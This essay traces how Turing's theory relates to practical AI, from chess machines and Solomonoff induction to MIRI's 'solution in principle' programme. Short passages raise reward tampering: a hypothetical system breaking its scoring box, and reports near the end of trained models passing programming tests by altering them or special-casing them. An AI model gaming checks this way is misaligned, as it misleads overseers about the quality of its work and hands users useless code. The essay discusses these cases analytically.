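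In *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, Sloman (1996) had also objected that Turing's notion of computation is too general to explain minds. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are abstract structures rather than processes. To explain a mind, one has to say what its parts are, how they affect each other, and which of them work like beliefs or desires. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, extend the objection to timing and interaction. One can't tell from a table of inputs and outputs whether a tortoise will turn before it hits the wall, or how its own movement changes what it sees next. They accept that a Turing machine can compute every function that systems with these features compute. They compare the theory of computability to knowledge of bricks, which an architect needs but which isn't enough to design a house.

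All this seems right about explaining a particular mind, but it doesn't explain why the two lines of machine led to one that could do the work of both. Sloman's history accounts for a machine that weaves and calculates, but it gives no reason to expect that the same machine could imitate the homeostat, Hebb's cells, the perceptron and whatever architecture a researcher thinks of next. Researchers who compare architectures by writing programs assume that new architectures will not need new hardware. Turing's theorem justifies this assumption for anything that follows a finite table, apart from limits on speed and memory.

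A defender of Sloman could answer that people learn this by using computers. In the 1960s IBM sold machines that could run programs written for its older models, and someone who had seen a few such cases might well generalise from them. They would probably be right, but like Babbage and Lovelace they would be relying on a list of examples, and would have no way to judge whether there were exceptions.

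Early AI researchers seem to have adopted standard computers mostly because of experience with them. In a letter in SAILDART (1980), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that Turing's idea of using standard computers instead of special machines "has won". He thought this took until about 1960 because many of those who took up artificial intelligence earlier "didn't really know about computers and programming". McCarthy had been interested in the subject since 1949 but did not base his ideas on computers until he spent the summer of 1955 at an IBM laboratory. He did not mention Turing's 1936 theorem in his explanation.

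### What the makers of large neural networks use

Today's large language models descend from Rosenblatt's perceptron more directly than from Turing's machine table. They are networks with many layers and billions of weights, first trained to predict the next piece of a text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers the error from 1.61 to 1.39. The computer uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats the process on more text.

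The main mathematical ingredients of modern neural networks are older than 1936. In 1847 Augustin-Louis Cauchy described how to minimise a quantity by repeatedly stepping in the direction that reduces it fastest. In 1913 Andrei Markov built a very small statistical model of language by counting 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. He found that a vowel followed another vowel about 13 per cent of the time and followed a consonant about 66 per cent of the time. Markov lacked data, layers of adjustable weights and, above all, hardware. The makers of modern networks spend much of their effort on chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once, and they choose a network's size by measuring how the error falls as they add weights, text and computing time.

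Modern neural networks rely on universal hardware. A researcher who redesigns a network edits a program and runs it on the same chips as before, whereas Rosenblatt had to wire up motors. But relying on universality doesn't require knowing about it. For two years Zuse used a machine that was universal in Rojas's limited sense, without having the concept of universality. A researcher can explain why a model's error fell, or why it handles one language better than another, in terms of data, probability and optimisation, and mentioning Turing machines would add nothing to the explanation.

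Turing's theory becomes useful when someone asks what all networks of a certain kind can compute. Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer reads a limited stretch of text, called its context window, produces one more piece, adds it to the text and starts again. In 2022 experiments showed that these models solve arithmetic problems better when they write out intermediate steps. As with computers, the theory came after the practice. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal explained part of the reason by proving that a transformer that must answer at once can compute only a restricted class of functions, because it has a fixed number of layers, while one that can first write as much as it likes can imitate a Turing machine step by step.

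Earlier proofs of this kind needed the network's numbers to become more precise, or the network itself to grow, as the input got longer. In 2025 Qian Li and Yuyi Wang removed both requirements by proving that for any Turing machine there is a transformer of fixed size and fixed precision that simulates it, given a long enough context window. Their transformer reads the oldest symbol in the window and writes new symbols at the end, much as Post's normal systems of the 1920s did. The weights correspond to the machine table and the window to the tape, so the result is a modern version of McCulloch and Pitts's unproved remark about networks with and without a tape.

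Also in 2025, Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved a counterpart to Turing's other main result. They showed that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The prompt serves the same purpose as the standard description in Turing's 1936 paper.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text will find them. A model may still make mistakes in a long addition that a small Turing machine would get right. Turing's claim that enough units could be organised to do any job had the same weakness. The theorems are therefore of little help to people trying to improve language models.

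Turing's theory is more useful to someone who wants to guarantee a model's behaviour. If the context window could grow without limit, no general method could tell, for every transformer and every prompt, whether the model would ever produce a particular word. For a model that has a finite window and always picks the likeliest continuation, as for any computer with a finite memory, the question can be answered in principle by running it until it produces the word, stops or repeats an earlier state. But a window of a million pieces of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5,000,000 possible contents, so nobody can rely on waiting for a repetition. An engineer who had never heard of Turing would also test such a model on samples, but might still hope that someone would one day write a program that made the samples unnecessary for every model.

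## Chess and the need for a solution in principle

For a hundred years before Turing's theory existed, people argued about whether a machine could play chess, so the argument shows how much they could work out without it.

In 1836 the American writer Edgar Allan Poe went to see a famous chess-playing automaton that Johann Maelzel had brought on tour to Richmond, Virginia. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian baron, had built it in 1769. A figure dressed as a Turk sat behind a box of machinery and beat nearly everyone who played against it. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints the essay in which Poe correctly argued that a man was hiding inside.

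As part of his case, he noted that the figure's clothes stirred at the shoulder about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back a move in that interval, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet undone the move on the figure's board. So somebody other than Maelzel was watching the opponent.

Poe also thought he could prove his conclusion without examining the machine. He compared it with Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation, the data determine the first step, the first step determines the second, and so on, so a set of wheels can go through them in order. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and different spectators would advise different moves. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, Poe wrote, the opponent's will would interrupt and disarrange them.

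### The rule Poe missed

Poe was right that the rules of chess do not determine the moves. White has 20 legal moves at the start, and the rules favour none of them. But a player can add a rule, such as playing the legal move that comes first alphabetically. Each move then follows from the position as necessarily as the next digit of a sum. The opponent's will makes no difference, because the machine needs only a reply to every position that might come up, not a prediction of the opponent's moves. In the terms used for Turing's machines, a chess player can be a function from positions to moves, and the opponent helps to supply the inputs.

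A machine that chose the first move in alphabetical order would play terribly. Poe also argued that a real chess machine would always win, because the principle for winning one game could be extended to win every game. He took the Turk's occasional losses as evidence that it was not a pure machine. He was nearly right about the principle, but he ignored the computation it would require. A machine that applies a perfect method only to a limited depth can play quite well and still lose.

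Ashford (2017), in *The Mechanical Turk*, points out that Poe could not have known in 1836 that the Analytical Engine was making his idea of a calculating machine obsolete. By 1841, in "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", Poe described good chess as mostly attention and memory. Ashford suggests that he may have read about the new engine by then, and names two publications that mentioned it, though Poe may simply have come to think less of chess.

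### Babbage's automaton

Babbage could have corrected Poe. In his 1864 memoirs (reproduced by Standard Ebooks), he recalled asking people of every class and age whether games of skill required human reason, and almost all said yes. A few with mathematical training accepted that a machine might play in theory, but thought the number of combinations made it impossible to build one.

Babbage reasoned that an automaton could play a whole game of chess if it could find the best move from any arrangement of the pieces. After it moves and its opponent replies, the board shows another arrangement, and by assumption the automaton can find the best move from that one too. This answers Poe's point about the opponent's will, and Babbage needed no theory of computation to make this argument.

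Babbage then listed what the automaton has to check. It checks whether it has already won or lost, whether it can win on this move and, if not, whether the opponent could win on the next one and whether it can prevent that. It also checks whether it can make a move that threatens to win in two ways at once. If none of these checks decides the move, it must look three or more moves ahead. Babbage worked through noughts and crosses, found that the number of combinations was small, and sketched a mechanism. He hoped to pay for the Analytical Engine by exhibiting the game with figures of two children, a lamb and a cock, but decided it would take too much of his time.

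When two moves were equally good, Babbage had the machine count the games it had won and play one move if the number was even and the other if it was odd. *The Metaphysics of an Automaton* (The Spectator, 1864) argued that this showed a difference between machines and minds, because an automaton needs a rule even where there is no reason for one, while a person can simply choose, and this free choice requires consciousness. It is hard to see why, since any way of picking between equally good moves will do, and a person who tosses a coin has not shown more intelligence than a machine that counts its wins.

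Babbage misjudged the difficulty of chess for the Analytical Engine because he considered how many combinations it could represent rather than how long it would take to examine them. He allowed for games of a hundred moves on each side and concluded that the combinations available in the engine "enormously surpassed" what chess required. A thousand columns of fifty digits can be set in 10^50,000 ways, certainly enough to represent any one game. But to find the best move by looking ahead, the engine would have to go through the possible games one after another, at about one addition a second.

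### Torres Quevedo's endgame machine

Torres Quevedo built a machine that played a chess endgame, with a king and a rook against a human opponent's lone king. González de Posada and González Redondo (2005), in *Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852-1936)*, date it to about 1912, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo* dates it to 1911. The machine detected the pieces electrically and moved its own with a mechanical arm. The opponent could make any legal move, but the machine always won, and a gramophone announced the checkmate.

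Torres Quevedo later wrote that he had built his chess machine to prove by experiment his claim that an automaton can follow any rules its builder chooses. The machine refutes Poe, because its moves are all determined even though its opponent can move freely. It plays only the ending of king and rook against king. Three pieces can stand on the board in at most 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, so a rule for this ending has to cover few positions. Nobody could tell from the machine whether a similar rule existed for the whole game.

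Torres Quevedo also extended the idea from chess to conversation. Descartes had held that an automaton might speak but could never speak reasonably. According to *El autómata con discernimiento de Torres Quevedo*, he answered by imagining a machine with thousands or millions of switches, each with a position for every letter and punctuation mark. A question would be spelled out by setting the switches, and each question would trigger its own electromagnet, which would start a phonograph with the reply already recorded. He conceded that writing all the replies would not be easy.

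A machine that looked up its replies in a table would be impractical, because with 40 characters there are about 10^160 possible questions 100 characters long. A table of sensible replies could exist, but the design gives no method for filling it in. The builder would have to do all the thinking beforehand, as Torres Quevedo said. So even with unlimited time and memory, the machine is not yet a solution in principle, meaning an exact procedure that would solve the problem. Chess has one, because its rules determine which table is right.

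### Zermelo's theorem

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position could be "determined or at least defined in a mathematically objective manner" (quoted in MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*). According to Schwalbe and Walker's *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997), he answered that White is in a winning position if White can win whatever Black does. If not, White may still be able to put off losing forever, which Zermelo counted as a draw. If White can't do that either, Black can force a win. This led to a theorem whose modern form, given in Amir and Evstigneev's *On Zermelo's theorem* (2017), is that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. If the last is true, Poe's perfect machine would not always win, because a perfect opponent could always force a draw.

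Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win could take. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because a player who returns to a position could have played the later move the first time. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed a gap in this argument, which was that the opponent might not play the same way again. László Kalmár, also Hungarian, filled the gap a year or so later.

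Kalmár's description of White's winning positions can be turned into a method for finding them:

1. Collect every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Add every position from which White, to move, can reach one already in the collection.
3. Add every position in which Black has to move and every legal move leads into the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.

Chess has finitely many positions, so working backwards from the final ones must eventually end. A person could in principle do this with pencil and paper, without any insight. Kalmár wanted to prove a theorem about repeated positions, not to calculate anything, but someone who read him in 1930 could have seen that chess has a solution in principle. Computers have since used this method to settle every position with seven pieces or fewer.

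This needed no definition of "method". Proving Poe's claim that no machinery could play chess, which he called capable of "mathematical demonstration", would have required a definition of a machine.

### Looking ahead, and what it costs

Chess programs usually look ahead from the current position. The standard method is minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has two replies to each, and the game then ends. A win for White counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a win for Black as −1.

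| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Value of the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Black will choose whichever reply gives the lower number, so the value of each move is the minimum of its row. White chooses the move with the highest value, which is B, so the position is worth 0. Move A would win if Black blundered, but minimax assumes that Black won't. The same step applies one move earlier. If Black could have gone into this position or into another worth 1, Black would have chosen this one. Working back like this from the end of every possible game gives the value of the opening position and a best move in every position.

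Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated how long a machine would take to examine every possible game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one game every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. This is an underestimate, since the exact division gives about 3 × 10^106 years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, considers 100,000 modern processors working together, which would be about 10^8 times faster but still far too slow.

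Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the best move for every position. He put the number of positions at roughly 10^43, far fewer than the number of games, because many games pass through the same position. But a machine that handled one position every microsecond would need about 3 × 10^29 years to go through them all once.

Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating who is ahead. In his formula a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility. If White has an extra knight and Black has two extra pawns, White is ahead by 1. Minimax then uses these estimates in place of real results. Shannon saw that an estimate made halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading, and suggested a second kind of program that followed forceful moves further and ignored pointless ones. In 1997 IBM's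 Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

None of this depended on the 1936 theory. Minimax requires only a finite game with exact rules, which Zermelo had. Because of universality, Shannon could write a minimax program for a general-purpose computer instead of building a dedicated machine, as Torres Quevedo had to do for his endgame.

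### Yudkowsky's argument from Poe's mistake

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a general lesson from Poe's essay, set out in Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*. He called Poe's remark amazingly sophisticated for its time, since it picks out the very feature that makes chess hard to compute, the multiplying number of possible moves. It was also entirely wrong. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly like this:

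1. A program that solves a problem on a limited computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.
2. So a person who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with limited power either.
3. That person doesn't just lack a fast computer. They are "in some sense confused" about what work the problem requires.

Poe wouldn't have known how to make even the largest computer imaginable play chess, whereas Shannon would have known and lacked only the computer. Yudkowsky accepted that someone who knows the solution in principle may still be decades away from a practical one.

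In a 2015 post called *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares applied the argument to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Soares was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He asked what researchers would still be unable to solve even if the problem were much simpler. His example was programming a Jupiter-sized computer to produce as much diamond as possible, which nobody knew how to do.

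To explain why, he described a task that researchers did know how to do by brute force. An indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every Turing machine up to some size as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict its observations, and choose answers that the remaining ones predict will score well. This method doesn't require understanding how any of the hypotheses work. But the box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the plan with the highest predicted score may be to break it open and alter the scoring.

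Nothing outside the program can score it on real diamonds, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count those bonded to four others. It would have to keep doing this correctly even after its model changed to represent atoms as made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares wrote that nobody could do this even by brute force, and that MIRI would concentrate on problems of this sort. He wanted the resulting concepts more than the programs, just as chess researchers had got the concept of the game tree from Shannon without ever searching all of it.

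Soares supported this with two historical examples. Kolmogorov gave probability a firm foundation long before anyone used it in AI, and Turing and Church developed a theory that "proved quite useful once computers were developed". The second example is weaker than it looks, because several of the first computer designers did not know the theory and others made little use of it.

### The critics, and MIRI since 2015

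In a reply to the post, Jacob Cannell said he thought the approach belonged to an older kind of computer science that looked for exact solutions. He compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where every method is an approximation and people find out which is better by trying them. He also thought that unlimited computing power could lead researchers to the wrong algorithm. For example, simulating an infinite universe needs a method whose amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the universe, and a bigger computer doesn't help anyone find it. Another reader added that a system with limited resources switches between rough models of the world and never has a single true one, so the diamond problem may look quite different for a real machine.

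Soares answered that he wasn't looking for exact solutions either. The builders of expert systems in the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, could have defended their complicated methods in the same way. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to reason with networks of probabilities, which made a whole class of improvised methods unnecessary. Cannell replied that this had happened in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-written systems dominated most others until neural networks replaced them.

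In the same exchange, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI system builds its model of the world. He expected a clear explanation of the algorithm, rather than the programmer not knowing either because "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". So far, the answer he didn't expect has been much closer to the truth.

MIRI did have one clear success of the kind Soares wanted. He had asked how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics, such as the probability that the billionth digit of π is a 7 before anyone works it out. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time. It is far too slow to run on anything interesting, and seems to have had little effect on how companies build AI systems. In 2017 MIRI began a separate, mostly private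 line of research, which it reported in 2020 had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

This record suggests the programme was a poor plan, but it doesn't necessarily weaken Yudkowsky's argument. The diamond problem remains unsolved, and researchers have met it again in trained networks. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center asked how to get a network that guards a diamond to report whether the diamond is still there, rather than what a person watching the cameras would believe.

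### Learning from data

Unlike chess, which has fixed rules, most of what people now use AI for has to be learned from examples. The solution in principle for such tasks does involve Turing's work. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published this solution in 1964. His hypotheses are all the programs for a universal machine, and a program *n* binary digits long starts with a weight of 2^−*n*, so shorter programs count for more. To predict what comes next, one discards the programs whose output contradicts the data and adds up the weights of the rest.

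Suppose the data so far are 0101 and there are only three programs:

| What the program prints | Length | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00000000... | 3 | 1/8 |
| 01010101... | 5 | 1/32 |
| 01011111... | 9 | 1/512 |

The first program contradicts the data. The second predicts 0 and the third predicts 1, so the probability of 0 is 1/32 divided by (1/32 + 1/512), which is 16/17, or about 94 per cent. Solomonoff proved that the method, when it includes every program, learns any pattern a computer could generate. If the data come from computable probabilities that take a program of *k* digits to describe, the squared errors of all its predictions add up, on average, to at most about 0.35*k*, however many predictions it makes.

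The universal machine puts every computable hypothesis on one list. It also makes the choice of machine fairly unimportant, because if one universal machine needs *c* extra digits to imitate another, the weights differ by at most a factor of 2^*c*, however much data comes in.

But Solomonoff's method can't be carried out, even with unlimited time and memory. A program may print 0101 and then run on without printing anything more. To know whether to count it, one has to know whether it will ever print another digit, and no method can tell this in every case. If one runs all the programs a few steps at a time, the totals will rise towards the right values, but there is no way of knowing how close they are. So Solomonoff's ideal is not strictly a solution in principle. Soares avoided this problem by limiting the size of the hypotheses, though a limit on running time is needed too. With both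 limits the procedure is exact, but with programs of up to 1,000 digits it would have to try more than 10^301 of them.

Yudkowsky's third step therefore needs an exception. Someone may be unable to state a program because they are confused, or because none exists and they can prove it. Turing's theory lets people tell these cases apart.

The mathematics of 1935 was also enough for a solution in principle to most learning, without Turing's definition of computability. By the late 1920s logicians could have listed every primitive recursive rule for generating a sequence and given the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. They could then have predicted the next digit by adding up the weights of the rules that fit the digits so far. Each of these rules always produces its next digit, so the totals could be calculated as exactly as anyone liked. The method would have missed only sequences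 that no such rule generates, which hardly anyone outside logic would ever meet, and only the claim to cover every computable pattern had to wait for Turing's definition. Nobody seems to have proposed the method.

### Networks that came before the explanation

The success of trained networks seems to refute Yudkowsky. Someone who had never heard of minimax could train a network to predict strong players' moves from records of their games, and it would play well. With a modern computer and a million games, Poe could have built a chess machine without being able to say how chess could be solved.

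This doesn't refute his first step, because "train this network on these games" is a program, and it would work on an unlimited computer too. But although he infers a lack of understanding from the lack of a program, having a program doesn't imply understanding. People can now state a program that succeeds while still being confused about why it does, and for many tasks nobody has cleared up that confusion.

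Soares answered in a footnote that deep learning is a powerful tool for problems people already know how to solve by brute force. These include chess, predicting the next word of a text, and proving theorems, where a machine can list all proofs. The argument is less convincing for giving useful advice, because nobody has written down an exact test of good advice for a brute-force search to maximise. Companies train models on examples and on people's judgments of the models' answers, which works because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one.

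To train a network, a person still needs some of what Poe lacked, namely the idea that a task can be a function from inputs to outputs, and a way to score the outputs. This is much less than a solution in principle, because the person does not need a procedure for finding good outputs. Babbage met the first of these requirements in 1864.

Soares's worry about the destructible box still applies to scoring. Researchers have caught trained models passing programming tests by altering the tests, or by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, so useless programs got high scores. In his post, Soares argued that trial and error would not be enough for machines more intelligent than people, whose shortcuts might go unnoticed, though he did not deny that it could produce capable systems. Networks that play chess or write programs, however well, don't settle whether he was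 right, because people can check who won the game and run the program.
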